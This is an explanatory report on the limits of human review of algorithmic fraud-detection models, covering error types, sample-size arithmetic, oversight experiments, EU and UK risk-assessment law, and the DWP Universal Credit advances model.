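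The reviewers also had little reason to look for innocent explanations, because the tax authorities had to recover enough money from supposed fraudsters to cover the cost of finding them. A missing signature on a childcare contract was enough for the authorities to reclaim all the benefits a family had received, which could amount to tens of thousands of euros.

The Dutch authorities falsely accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud, and the government resigned over the scandal in 2021. Amnesty International also blames harsh rules and rigid interpretations of the law, so better access to information would not have prevented all the harm. Even a reviewer who learned that a parent had simply forgotten to sign could have applied the rule and reclaimed the money.

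### What each kind of error requires

A reviewer can recognise at least four kinds of error from one case, but each requires different access.

| Error | What the reviewer might notice | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong or outdated record | An account that is supposedly two days old has orders from 2018 | The values the model used, and the original records |
| Mistaken identity | A fraud report belongs to someone else with the same name | Identifying details in both files, and a way to ask the person |
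| Innocent explanation | The unfamiliar shipping address belongs to the customer's sister | Contact with the customer, time to check the answer, and authority to act on it |
| New fraud pattern | The order resembles a scam that another shop reported last week | Recent warnings from outside the model's data, and a chance to see orders with low scores |

The workers in Allegheny County could not see the model's inputs, so they could make a good decision about a family without learning that the software had read three earlier reports as zero. Someone who saw both the actual count and the model's input could have reported the fault after a single case.

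Mistaken identity is harder to notice, because the records may all be correct but linked to the wrong person. If the file contains only a name and a risk score, nothing in it looks wrong. A date of birth or an old address may reveal the mix-up, and the person will often know at once that the fraud report isn't about them.

An innocent explanation usually has to come from the customer, and a thief can invent one too. "It's a present for my sister" is weak evidence, while confirmation through the card's bank is much stronger. Unless the merchant's analysts escalate the order, they can find an innocent explanation only if it is visible on the screen.

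A new type of fraud can be obvious to an analyst who has just read about it, even though the model has no past examples to learn from. But without those examples, the model may give such orders low scores, and then most of them would never reach the analyst.

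## Errors that no single case reveals

Some faults in a model leave every file looking normal. To find them, someone has to compare many cases, usually including some that no reviewer saw. The comparison they need depends on the fault.

### Twice as many false alarms in one group

Suppose a bank's model flags customers for fraud review. Among legitimate customers, it flags 4% in group A and 8% in group B. Fraud is also about twice as common in group B.

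| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate customers | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Legitimate customers flagged | 400 (4%) | 800 (8%) |
| Fraudsters | 250 | 500 |
| Fraudsters flagged | 200 (80%) | 400 (80%) |
| Share of flagged customers who are fraudsters | 33% | 33% |

The model might flag an honest customer in group B who has a new phone and has recently made three transfers to someone they had never paid before. It flags honest customers in group A for the same reasons, so the file looks ordinary. The model flagged 800 honest customers in group B, but at group A's rate it would have flagged only 400. A reviewer can't tell from a single file whether that customer is one of the extra 400.

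Learning how every flagged case ended would not reveal the gap to a reviewer. In both groups, one in three flagged customers is a fraudster, so the reviewer might conclude that the model treats the groups alike. Finding the gap requires dividing the number of legitimate customers flagged in each group, 400 and 800, by all the legitimate customers in that group, and reviewers never see 18,800 of those 20,000 people.

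*The Impact of Presentation Style on Human-In-The-Loop Detection of Algorithmic Bias* (Law, Malik and colleagues, 2020) cites journalists' finding that COMPAS, a tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, misclassified Black defendants as high risk twice as often as white defendants.

Because fraud is more common in group B, a sound model may well give the group's honest members higher scores on average, so a gap like this does not prove that the model is unsound. Someone has to measure the gap before anyone can ask whether the bank should accept it, which is a question of law and policy.

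Measuring it takes a fairly large sample, since a small one could show a gap by chance. Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues (2026), in *Measures of classification bias derived from sample size analysis*, use a standard approximation for the number of people needed in each group:

*N* = ½ × [ (*z*α + *z*β) / (arcsin √ε₁ − arcsin √ε₂) ]².

Here ε₁ and ε₂ are the two error rates. The *z* values depend on how often the test may report a gap that does not exist and how often it must detect one that does. With the common choices of 5% and 80%, they add up to about 2.8. For error rates of 4% and 8%, the formula gives about 540 legitimate customers per group, and another common approximation gives about 550. The bank has to know that these customers are all legitimate, and it has to know each one's group.

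Smaller gaps take many more people to detect. To tell a false-positive rate of 4% from one of 5%, the bank would need about 6,700 legitimate customers per group. If the rates were 0.4% and 0.8%, it would need about 5,700, even though the model would still be flagging legitimate customers in one group twice as often as in the other.

Ivrissimtzis and colleagues point out that *N* also indicates how long an organisation can use a model before its bias becomes detectable. With 550 legitimate customers in each group, the model in the example would already have flagged about 44 of them in group B and 22 in group A.

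### Scores that mean less than they seem to

A model is well calibrated if its scores match how often fraud occurs, so that about 60% of the cases it scores at 60% are fraudulent. If only 30% of them are, a reviewer can't tell from one honest customer with a 60% score, because a well-calibrated model would also give some honest customers that score.

This error takes far fewer cases to detect than the gap between groups. If three of ten orders with a 60% score prove fraudulent, the model could still be well calibrated, since a count that low would occur by chance about 5% of the time. If six of 20 prove fraudulent, the chance of a count that low falls below 1%. A reviewer who learned the outcomes and sorted them by score could therefore notice a large calibration error within a day or two of work.

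An explanation of the score would not expose the error, because it only divides the model's score among its features. *Explainable and Adaptive Machine Learning for Fraud Risk Detection* (2026), a paper on digital banking in Bangladesh, treats calibration and explanation as complementary, because a model may need calibration before its scores mean anything, and reviewers may still need explanations.

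A score can also be calibrated on average but wrong for each group. For example, among cases with a 60% score, 70% of group A's and 50% of group B's might be fraudulent. If both groups have the same number of these cases, the overall fraud rate is 60%, which matches the score.

### Behaviour that changes after training

Drift means that the relationship between the features and fraud has changed since the model was trained. Suppose the large merchant's customers start sending orders to parcel lockers. The model was trained on older orders, in which different shipping and billing addresses were a warning sign, so it now gives many honest orders higher scores.

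An analyst may recognise the locker and approve the order. That corrects one outcome, but the merchant still doesn't know that thousands of other orders have the same problem. Finding that out requires comparing fraud rates among orders with similar scores from different months. If fraud in the review band fell from 15% to 8%, a standard test would need about 320 orders from each period to detect the change. The band contains about 600 orders a day, so the merchant would have enough cases within a day, but waiting for cardholders to dispute the fraudulent payments would take longer.

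Thieves change their behaviour too. If they start leaving stolen accounts unused for a month before buying anything, fraudulent orders may score below 500, and the merchant will approve them automatically. The fraud rate in the review band might then go down while the merchant's losses go up.

### Labels that record who was investigated

A model can also learn from past investigations rather than from fraud itself. Suppose a city has two districts, North and South, with 1,000 welfare recipients each, and 50 in each claim money they are not entitled to. The city investigated 400 people in North and 100 in South, chosen in ways unrelated to guilt. It found 20 cheats in North and five in South.

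If the training data label everyone who was not caught as honest, the fraud rate appears to be 2% in the North district and 0.5% in the South district. A model trained on these data rates people in North as four times as likely to cheat, although the true rate is 5% in both districts. A reviewer who opens a single file from North cannot see this error, because the address is correct and the score follows from the data.

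The usual accuracy tests don't reveal the problem, because the cases set aside for testing have the same kind of labels as the training cases. A model that reproduces the false ratio of four to one will look well calibrated.

The error can also grow. If the city follows the model and investigates 450 people in North and 50 in South next time, it will find about 22 cheats in North and two or three in South. North will then appear to have nine times as much fraud as South. Each of these findings may be correct and may strengthen the reviewers' trust in the model.

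To detect the error, the city would have to investigate random samples from both districts and compare the results. The same difficulty arises outside welfare. Law and colleagues describe a model that learns from past employee appraisals and so may pick up the prejudices of the managers who wrote them.

### Cases that never reach a reviewer

The large merchant uses scores to decide about 85% of its transactions automatically, apart from those its own rules send to review. If a thief's order scores 480, no analyst has a chance to stop it.

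In the dataset that Amarasinghe and colleagues used, about 190,000 transactions scored below 500. If 1% of these were fraudulent, that would be 1,900 frauds. The review band contained roughly 5,100 frauds, so analysts who caught half of them would stop about 2,550. Even perfect analysts, who would stop all 5,100, would miss the other 1,900 because those transactions fell outside the band. They also couldn't help any honest customers among the roughly 7,400 whose orders scored above 617.

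The review band can also hide a difference between groups. If most false alarms in group B score above 617, the merchant refuses these orders automatically, and the analysts may see a balanced mix of customers. Hsee and Li (2022), in *A framing effect in the judgment of discrimination*, found that people judging discrimination overlook information they could infer but do not see, and expect equal numbers from each group in whatever they are shown. An analyst whose queue is half group A and half group B may therefore think the model is fair, even if group B makes up only a tenth of all customers.

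Jesus and colleagues describe the review band as the transactions the model is less certain about. A queue chosen this way leaves out the model's confident errors, which a new kind of fraud can easily produce.

Tao and Jiang (2026), in *PAIRAUDIT*, tested a way to find errors that network security models make with high confidence when classifying connections or devices as harmless or malicious. Reviewers can check 10% of the cases, normally those with the least certain classifications. PairAudit replaces up to a third of these with more certain cases whose classifications look unusual given those of the devices or connections linked to them. For example, a server classified as harmless might stand out because most of the machines it connects to are classified as malicious, unless this is normal for servers of its kind.

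Before making the whole exchange, PairAudit tests it on pairs of cases. Each pair has one of the proposed additions and one of the cases they would replace. Reviewers label both, and the exchange goes ahead only if the results so far suggest it will correct more errors. These trial reviews count towards the 10%.

In the four main tests, the researchers trained the model without one type of attack and then included that type among the cases to classify. PairAudit prioritized cases that the model had labeled harmless.

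| Attack missing from training | Cases | Reviews allowed | Errors corrected by reviewing the least certain cases | Errors corrected with PairAudit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random inputs meant to crash software | 25,305 | 2,531 | 225 | 328 |
| Flooding a web server | 27,114 | 2,712 | 1,098 | 1,887 |
| Denial of service for ransom | 14,187 | 1,419 | 440 | 781 |
| Malicious code on web pages | 11,407 | 1,141 | 383 | 463 |

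The tests used the datasets' own labels in place of human reviewers, so every review was correct. The gains therefore came entirely from the choice of cases. In the test with web server flooding, that choice led the same number of reviews to correct 72% more errors.

PairAudit also has drawbacks. In the ransom test, it corrected 461 more errors on the new attack but 121 fewer on familiar cases. A simpler ranking method called Trust Score corrected more errors than PairAudit in two of the four tests. Tao and Jiang also tried PairAudit on unrelated data about physicists, where the exchange would have done harm. PairAudit abandoned the exchange after 66 reviews and corrected 23 fewer errors than the usual method, which corrected 1,120.

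Payments also have links that this kind of method could use, such as shared devices, cards and addresses. But the paper didn't test it on payments and used tasks chosen retrospectively, so a merchant should not expect gains of the same size. The results do support the broader point that a review queue based on uncertainty can miss many errors that a competent person would correct.

### Two experiments with biased advice

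Reviewers may not correct a model's bias even if they see all of its cases. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house research service, tested this with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*).

The researchers first recruited 528 members of the public as applicants. Each applicant added up numbers for five minutes, to measure how well they would do as an employee. Each also received a small loan that tripled in value and decided how much to pay back, to measure how they would behave as a borrower. The researchers used these results to train two kinds of model. The "generic" kind used gender and nationality, among other facts, while the "fair" kind left both out.

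The professionals then saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. They knew each applicant's age, gender, nationality, education, income and interview score, and their pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had performed. 460 decided alone, 474 had advice from the fair model and 477 from the generic one. The researchers told the last group that relying on the model might lead them to discriminate, and showed them how much weight it gave to gender and nationality.

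Gaudeul and colleagues report that the professionals followed the advice in 55% of cases, whether or not the model was biased. Choosing between the applicants by coin toss would match the advice half the time, so this is a weak influence. Most participants would have earned significantly more by following either model.

But the advice changed who got the job or the loan. Without a model, the professionals slightly favoured women and Germans. With the fair model, they no longer favoured women but still favoured Germans. The generic model favoured men and Germans, and participants who received its advice discriminated against women and Italians.

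Participants' own preferences also affected their choices, by about the same amount in all three groups. Before choosing, 51% said they preferred male applicants and 60% said they preferred Germans, though both nationalities tended to prefer their own. EU Policy Lab's *Fair decision-making* (2024), an early summary by the Joint Research Centre, says that the professionals largely ignored the advice and did so in line with their discriminatory preferences. Its later summary, EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), puts more weight on the finding that they followed both models equally. Both descriptions fit the data, because the professionals overrode a lot of advice but did not override the discriminatory model more often than the fair one.

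Participants had a financial reason to follow the generic model. They were paid for choosing applicants who performed well, and in the researchers' tests the generic model predicted performance correctly in about 91% of cases, compared with 85% for the fair model. Some participants may have understood the warning but put their pay first, so the result doesn't prove that they failed to understand it. In later interviews, professionals said that they put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness.

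In a University of Washington experiment, people followed biased advice much more closely (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025, *No Thoughts Just AI*). The 528 participants, recruited online, were asked to choose three of five candidates for a job interview. Two candidates were white, two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, and all four had similar qualifications. The fifth was clearly unsuitable, so participants had to choose either two white candidates and one non-white candidate or the reverse. Each participant did this four times, with four minutes per set of résumés. They chose once without recommendations, once with unbiased ones, once with moderately biased ones and once with severely biased ones.

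| Recommendations for high-status jobs | Share of recommendations that favoured white candidates | Share of choices with a white majority |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Unbiased | 50% | 49% |
| Moderately biased towards white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Severely biased towards white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderately biased against white candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Severely biased against white candidates | 0% | 9% |

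The analysis covered 1,526 choices. When the recommendations were moderately biased, people's choices were statistically indistinguishable from them. Experience in hiring made no detectable difference, and people who thought the recommendations were poor still shifted towards them.

The candidates were about equally qualified, so choosing two white candidates and one Black candidate was easy to defend, and the bias only shows when hundreds of such choices go the same way. The similar qualifications probably also explain much of the difference from the European result. When nothing in the résumés favours one candidate, following a recommendation is a natural way to break the tie. The European applicants, by contrast, differed in education, income and interview scores, and the professionals had just written down what they wanted.

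Neither experiment involved fraud, and each participant made only a few decisions. The experiments show that people can pass on a model's bias without noticing or correcting it, but they don't show what a reviewer might learn over several years in the same job.

A warning might work better in other conditions. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) compares parole decisions that people made alone, with AI advice, and with AI advice plus an explanation of its bias, and concludes that such explanations can make the joint decisions fairer. The Joint Research Centre's participants also had a warning, so warnings do not always help. Before anyone can write a warning, someone has to find the bias by comparing many cases.

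### What experienced reviewers can notice

Experienced analysts might object that they do not judge cases in isolation. At a minute per case, an analyst sees several hundred orders a day and may well notice that orders to parcel lockers keep turning out to be legitimate. Such knowledge can be valuable: Fraud Sciences, an early fraud detection company, built its model partly on what its analysts had noticed.

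People are much worse at comparing groups from memory than from a table. *Women acknowledge presence of workplace discrimination; rarely believe it applies to them*, in The University Record, describes studies in which students looked for sex discrimination in a fictional company with ten departments. Half saw all the salaries and performance data in one table, and the others saw one department at a time. Those with the table were much more likely to spot the discrimination. A fraud review queue is closer to seeing one department at a time, and it also leaves out everyone the model did not flag.

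People also find unfairness harder to notice when it is less obvious. In *Organization of Information and the Detection of Gender Discrimination*, an experiment with a similar fictional company, people easily noticed when the better-qualified sex earned less within a department. They found it harder to notice when it earned more, but not by as much as its qualifications justified. A model that flags honest people in one group slightly too often is more like this harder case.

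Expectations can also mislead reviewers. In *On Bias in Detecting Bias*, Jakob, Shechter and colleagues (2026) had people look for gender discrimination in individual decisions about pay raises. Participants knew the rule for who deserved a raise, so they could check each decision, which a fraud reviewer usually cannot do. They suspected discrimination more readily when a decision fitted a familiar pattern, such as a woman not getting a raise. In signal detection terms, this expectation changed their threshold for objecting rather than their ability to tell fair decisions from unfair ones. Fraud analysts who expect a model to be biased against a certain group may similarly see evidence of that bias in their queue whether or not it exists.

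People without technical training can spot bias when they see pooled data. *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias* (2026) describes a study in which 35 human resources employees and 35 job seekers used a dashboard showing results from a system that matches people to jobs. Most correctly identified the most disadvantaged group, and time spent on the task was the only significant predictor of success.

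A dashboard still needs careful design. Law and colleagues built a tool that calculated ten measures for each group and highlighted any that differed from the rest of the population at the 5% level. With six groups, that makes 60 comparisons, and the tool would highlight about three by chance even if the model treated everyone alike. In a small test, 16 participants each used two versions of the tool. When the tool listed only the highlighted measures, they tended to pay less attention to the others, even though they could look them up.

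Reviewers could therefore help find some of these errors if the merchant pooled their observations. If ten reviewers each see two locker orders a week, each has only about eight cases after a month, too few to reveal much, but together they have about 80. Feedback on outcomes would help them most with calibration and drift, because those errors can appear in the cases they already review. They could find fraud that the model scores as safe only if the merchant sent them some of the orders it now approves automatically. Even then, they would need figures for people outside the queue to tell whether legitimate customers in one group are flagged twice as often as others.

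There is little direct evidence on how well such arrangements work. The professionals whom Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed wanted feedback on whether their decisions were right and more guidance on when to override the model. The Joint Research Centre recommends monitoring outcomes continuously and giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases, but its experiment tested neither measure. According to Laux and Ruschemeier, the EU's AI Act appears to make the people who oversee a system responsible for checking whether it is as accurate as its provider promised. Those people would need results from many cases to do this.

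Developers also need to hear what reviewers find. Approving a locker order helps one customer, but if the analyst also sends the developers a short note, they might check all locker orders and retrain the model. If Allegheny County had regularly compared its hotline workers' decisions with the scores, it might have noticed the large number of investigations at certain scores and found the software fault earlier.

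## Whether risk assessments match the reviewer to the errors they list

Many organisations have to write a risk assessment before they use a model to make decisions about people. Human review is a good safeguard against a wrong address record but a poor one against a false positive rate that is twice as high in one group. An assessment that lists it for both will look complete but leave the second risk without real protection.

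### What the law requires

The broadest duty comes from Article 35 of the GDPR, which requires an organisation to carry out a data protection impact assessment if its use of personal data is likely to create a high risk for people. This covers extensive automated profiling that leads to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. The organisation must describe the processing, judge whether it is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks to people's rights, and set out "the measures envisaged to address the risks". The UK regulator's template has a row for each risk, with the measure that reduces it and the risk that remains. An organisation can write "human review" in every row, because neither the article nor the template requires it to explain how the reviewer would notice the problem.

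The EU's AI Act has stricter rules for systems that it classes as high-risk. Its list of high-risk uses, Annex III, includes systems with which public authorities evaluate whether people are eligible for essential benefits, or grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. It also includes credit scoring, but with an exception for systems that detect financial fraud. The large merchant's model is therefore not on the list, and neither is a bank's card-payment model. A model like Rotterdam's probably is, because a high score starts an inquiry that can end with the city reclaiming benefits. (An agency might reply that its model only does preparatory work for a caseworker. The act exempts some systems of that kind, but never those that profile people.)

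Article 9 comes closest to requiring a match between risks and safeguards. The developer of a high-risk system must identify the foreseeable risks, adopt "appropriate and targeted" measures to address them, and make sure the risk remaining from each hazard is acceptable. A strict regulator might read "targeted" as requiring evidence that the reviewer can see the error they are meant to catch, but the article does not explicitly require it.

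Article 14 of the act requires that people can oversee a high-risk system effectively, including by detecting anomalies and overriding outputs. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. Article 27 requires public bodies and some private ones to assess the effect on fundamental rights before they use such a system. The law firm DLA Piper's guide to these duties, *Human Oversight in Automated Decision-Making* (2026), notes that this assessment must describe how the organisation implements human oversight. The assessment must also list the specific harms that particular groups may suffer. An agency can complete both items without saying which of the harms its overseers could notice.

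The act as adopted in 2024 applied these duties to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026. The European Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal of November 2025 would postpone them to 2 December 2027 at the latest.

Canadian federal departments must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire that scores risk and mitigation separately. The scores place each system on one of four levels, and a person must make the final decision at levels III and IV. A department that earns at least 80% of the mitigation points gets a 15% reduction in its risk score. A system with 55% of the possible risk points would then drop from level III to level II, where it may decide without direct human involvement. The department might have earned the mitigation points by consulting the public and protecting privacy, neither of which would address the errors that a human decision-maker could have caught.

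### The May 2026 checklist

The closest recent attempt to match the reviewer to the errors listed is the *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*, which the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) published in May 2026 for EU institutions to assess their own oversight. The checklist is voluntary, and the EDPS warns in the introduction that human oversight is no "silver bullet".

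The checklist goes further than the UK regulator's five criteria for meaningful involvement by including measures of whether reviewers are right. Institutions should train reviewers on known failures, record how often they detect errors, and regularly plant false cases to see whether they respond. Reviewers should sometimes decide without the system's help, and they should have the power to stop the whole system if they suspect a general fault. Someone should examine a fixed share of the decision logs, for example 10%. If a system needs frequent human correction to avoid harm, the institution should deal with the underlying problem before putting the system into use.

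DLA Piper considers this focus on measurement one of the checklist's main strengths. But the checklist has no item that links each risk to a person who could see it, so an institution could report one error-detection rate for all risks. If it planted 40 false cases, all typing errors or mistaken identities, and its reviewers caught 36, it could report a detection rate of 90% even though the test contained no bias, drift or missed fraud.

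Some of the recommended checks could detect those errors, depending on how the institution sets them up. In the earlier example of a bank with 10,000 legitimate customers in each of two groups, a 10% sample of logs for all customers would include about 1,000 legitimate customers from each group. That is enough to detect the difference between false positive rates of 4% and 8%, if the bank can establish which customers were legitimate and which group each belonged to. If the bank logs only flagged customers, a 10% sample would include about 40 legitimate customers from one group and 80 from the other, but the logs would not show the total number of legitimate customers in each group, which the bank needs to calculate the rates.

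The checklist also recommends a second, independent reviewer for important decisions. If each reviewer catches 60% of wrong records and their mistakes are unrelated, together they catch 84%. But adding a second reviewer of the same file doesn't make it easier to notice that the model flags honest members of one group too often.

### Matching each risk to someone who could see it

Suppose a city has 20,000 benefit recipients and a model that refers the 500 with the highest scores to caseworkers each month. The caseworker has the score and the claimant's file, can phone the claimant, and decides whether the benefit continues. The city's risk assessment lists nine risks and gives the same safeguard for all of them: "A caseworker reviews every case before any decision."

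| Risk | Who could see it | From what information | When | Does the caseworker qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model uses a wrong or outdated record | Caseworker | The model's inputs and the original records | Before the decision | Yes, if the screen shows the inputs |
| The city confuses the claimant with someone else | Caseworker or claimant | Identifying details in both files | Before the decision | Yes |
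| The claimant has an innocent explanation | Claimant | Facts that the model was not given | Before the decision | Yes, if the caseworker asks |
| Honest people lose income during the review | Benefits manager | Payment dates of people later cleared | Within a few months | Partly: the caseworker can hurry, but may not control payments |
| The model flags honest members of one group more often | Analyst | Flags and true outcomes by group, including people the model did not flag | In a trial, then at intervals | No |
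| Scores overstate the probability of fraud | Analyst | Outcomes of many cases, sorted by score | After a few dozen completed reviews | No, unless someone pools the results |
| The model misses a type of fraud | Investigators and an analyst | Thorough checks of randomly chosen people with low scores | At intervals | No: these cases never arrive |
| Past investigations distort the training data | Developer or auditor | How the city chose whom to investigate | Before the model starts | No |
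| Caseworkers follow the score too readily | Supervisor | Decisions on similar cases with and without the score, or planted errors | At intervals | No: people are poor judges of their own bias |

The caseworker qualifies for three of the nine risks and partly for a fourth. The exact count means little because the city could divide its risks differently, but the last column shows where it has to assign someone else. The timing column also matters, because an auditor can discover distorted training data before the model affects anyone, while a caseworker starts work only after the model has flagged someone as suspect.

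The city could object, often correctly, that caseworkers reduce the harm from errors they cannot recognise. In the earlier bank example, the model flagged 1,200 honest customers. If reviewers clear 90% of them, 120 still get a wrong decision, 40 in group A and 80 in group B. The reviewers prevent 1,080 mistakes, which is a strong argument for having them.

But honest members of group B are still twice as likely to suffer a wrong decision, and twice as likely to be reviewed. A reviewer can be very good at reducing the number of wrong decisions without helping to measure this gap, so the assessment should credit reviewers with the reduction and name someone else to measure the gap.

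### The UK's model for benefit advances

People who claim Universal Credit can ask for an advance to cover their bills until the first payment. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) paid 1.4 million advances in 2024–25, worth £0.8 billion. Since May 2022, a machine learning model has scored these requests for fraud risk, and DWP staff decide on those it classes as high-risk.

DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, a fairness assessment from July 2025, is the most detailed public account. It describes several safeguards, the "ultimate" one being that a person always makes the decision. The employee doesn't see the score and doesn't know that the model sent the request. DWP also mixes in randomly chosen requests that the model rated low-risk, so that staff cannot assume every request they receive is suspicious.

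Hiding the score from reviewers is a sensible defence against automation bias, since they can't follow a score they haven't seen. They can still find a wrong record or an innocent explanation. But if they don't know which requests came from the model, they can't tell its developers that it keeps selecting the wrong people.

DWP looked for unfairness by comparing groups of claimants. For each group, it calculated how likely the model was to refer a request and how likely staff were to refuse a referred request, relative to a comparison group.

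| Group | Compared with | Likelihood of referral | Likelihood of refusal after referral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16 to 24 | Aged 35 to 44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 25 to 34 | Aged 35 to 44 | 1.13 | 1.22 |
| Aged 45 to 54 | Aged 35 to 44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55 to 65 | Aged 35 to 44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Aged 66 and over | Aged 35 to 44 | 49.24 | 0.23 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
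| People reporting an illness | People reporting none | 0.37 | 0.55 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |

The figure of 49 is unreliable because people aged 66 and over made up only 0.1% of the data and can get Universal Credit only in special circumstances. The results for people aged 55 to 65 are clearer. The model referred them 2.8 times as often as people aged 35 to 44, and staff then approved a larger share of their requests, so they were more than 2.8 times as likely to go through a review that found nothing wrong.

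Non-UK nationals were 2.27 times as likely to be in the high-risk group, and staff refused about the same share of requests from non-UK nationals as from UK nationals. The invented bank had the same pattern, although its model flagged honest members of one group twice as often as honest members of the other. DWP's figures suggest a similar gap between honest UK and non-UK applicants, but they cannot establish its size without reliable information on who was honest.

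DWP found these differences by comparing groups, and decided to retrain the model. An employee reading one request could not have found any of them. Yet DWP concluded that it was reasonable to keep using the model in the meantime and gave the human decision as a crucial reason, even though the differences had arisen while a person was deciding every referred request.

DWP's better argument is that the delay was small. Requests that staff approved after a referral from the model had a median wait one day longer than requests that no fraud control had stopped. This suggests that most honest applicants who were approved suffered little harm. But the median does not show how long the longest waits were, and the figure leaves out honest applicants whom staff refused.

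### When the reviewer also marks the model

DWP counts a referral as correct if an employee refuses the request. The department therefore judges the model by the decisions of the same employees who are supposed to protect people from the model's mistakes.

Suppose the model refers 1,000 requests from each of two groups to staff, and 200 in each group are fraudulent. Staff refuse 160 of the fraudulent requests in each group. They also refuse honest applicants who struggle to provide documents, 80 in group A and 240 in group B.

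| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent requests refused | 160 | 160 |
| Honest requests refused | 80 | 240 |
| "Correct" referrals out of 1,000 | 240 (24%) | 400 (40%) |

The model would seem much more accurate for group B, but only because staff wrongly refuse three times as many honest people there. If the model had also referred group B more often, the two results would count as consistent under DWP's method, and therefore as a good sign.

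Wrong refusals may also affect later versions of the model. According to DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* entry in the government's public register of algorithms, the model is trained on "historic Advances outcome data". If those outcomes include staff decisions, an honest applicant whom an employee refused becomes an example of fraud in the training data.

DWP does check for missed fraud by having staff also decide on a random sample of low-risk requests. It reports that the model is about three times as effective as a random sample at finding fraudulent requests. But this figure compares refusal rates, so it has the same weakness, because DWP records an applicant in the random sample as honest if staff miss a clever fraud.

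More thorough checks would help. In *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing* (2025), a letter to a committee of MPs, Schofield, the department's most senior official, says that DWP has no formal programme of random enquiries to measure how many advance requests are fraudulent. It does have such measurements for other spending. The National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2026) explains that DWP estimates fraud and error by sampling five or six benefits a year, and that 91% of its benefit spending in 2025–26 was on benefits it had sampled.

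The fairness assessment also covers only one characteristic protected by UK equality law, age. It does not compare people by race or sex because too few of those the model referred had answered the optional equality questions. For those risks, DWP has general safeguards and the human decision, but it has published no measurements.

The register entry is even less useful for matching risks to safeguards. Its field for risks and mitigations lists no specific risk and repeats DWP's conclusion that concerns about discrimination are minimal. DWP entered "N/A" for required training, perhaps because staff never operate the model. DWP also withheld the model's architecture, its development data and how often it is used.

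### What auditors and campaigners replied

DWP published its fairness figures after outside pressure. Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reported that an earlier internal analysis, released through a freedom of information request, had found significant differences by age, disability, marital status and nationality. Public Law Project's *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems says committee* quotes the conclusion of the Public Accounts Committee, the MPs who examine government spending, that DWP had "not yet done enough to understand the impact of machine learning". The department then promised to publish its analysis of bias.

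The National Audit Office read the published figures less favourably than DWP did. Its October 2025 report, *DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error*, described older claimants and non-UK nationals as over-referred and noted that they were more likely to have to find extra evidence. Honest people face this extra work even if the employee eventually makes the right decision.

Campaigners were more critical. Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk* calls the model "riddled with algorithmic bias" and reports that DWP went to court to keep details of its data risks secret. The published differences justify concern, but they could partly reflect real differences in fraud, or fraudsters who pretend to belong to a certain group. Public Law Project's *DWP’s annual report leaves many questions about AI and automation unanswered* makes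 the more modest criticism that the department gave little detail on its safeguards, and the register entry makes that criticism hard to rebut.

Another watchdog, the IMA, monitors the rights of EU citizens in the UK. It examined classified information on a visit to DWP and was satisfied that the model does not use nationality or anything similar as a risk factor (IMA, 2026). But a model can refer people of one nationality more often without using nationality, if features it does use are more common in that group. Checking for this takes evidence about the referrals, such as the 2.27 in DWP's own table, which a list of features cannot provide.

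There is also some doubt about how much the model achieves. Schofield wrote that it had directly saved less than £5 million in three years, from about 7,000 high-risk requests that staff refused. That is at most about £700 per refusal. DWP argues that its fraud controls as a whole have prevented far more, and estimates that fraud and error in advances fell to between zero and £60 million in 2024–25. According to Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, one critic pointed out that the department justifies the model partly by the scale of the fraud and partly by the model's effectiveness. A small saving weakens that justification.

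The position was not much clearer in late 2026. In October, a member of parliament asked about referrals by machine learning models and requested the rates for each protected characteristic. The reply in UK Parliament contains no such figures. It states that DWP does not use AI to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation". This is consistent with the advances model, which sends requests to an employee for a payment decision.

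The model that DWP was testing in November would select existing Universal Credit claims for review. The National Audit Office reports that about 6,000 people were already doing such reviews by March 2025, and that a smaller share of the claims they reviewed were incorrect than DWP expected. Better selection could therefore spare many honest claimants a review. But researchers quoted by IBTimes UK warn that some claimants could be at a disadvantage. Staff cannot tell from the claims they receive whether this is happening, because it depends on who is selected and who is not.

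Few other public bodies give enough detail for a comparison. Global Government Forum's *UK government use of data analytics to tackle fraud ‘underdeveloped’, say MPs* reports that the UK register had only 125 entries in early 2026, of which 11 mentioned fraud. The Public Accounts Committee said departments were not being transparent enough.

### Food-assistance errors that a check can and cannot reach

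*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026), a simulation study from the United States, comes much closer to matching reviewers to errors. It covers the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which helps low-income households buy food. From October 2027, states will have to cover part of the cost of benefits if their payment error rate reaches 6%. The rate is the sum of overpayments and underpayments as a share of all benefits.

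The data come from audits in which state officials re-examine a random sample of cases, interview the households again and collect new information. For each error, the auditors record where it occurred and what caused it. Chohlas-Wood used the causes to decide which errors an AI system could detect by reading the case file.

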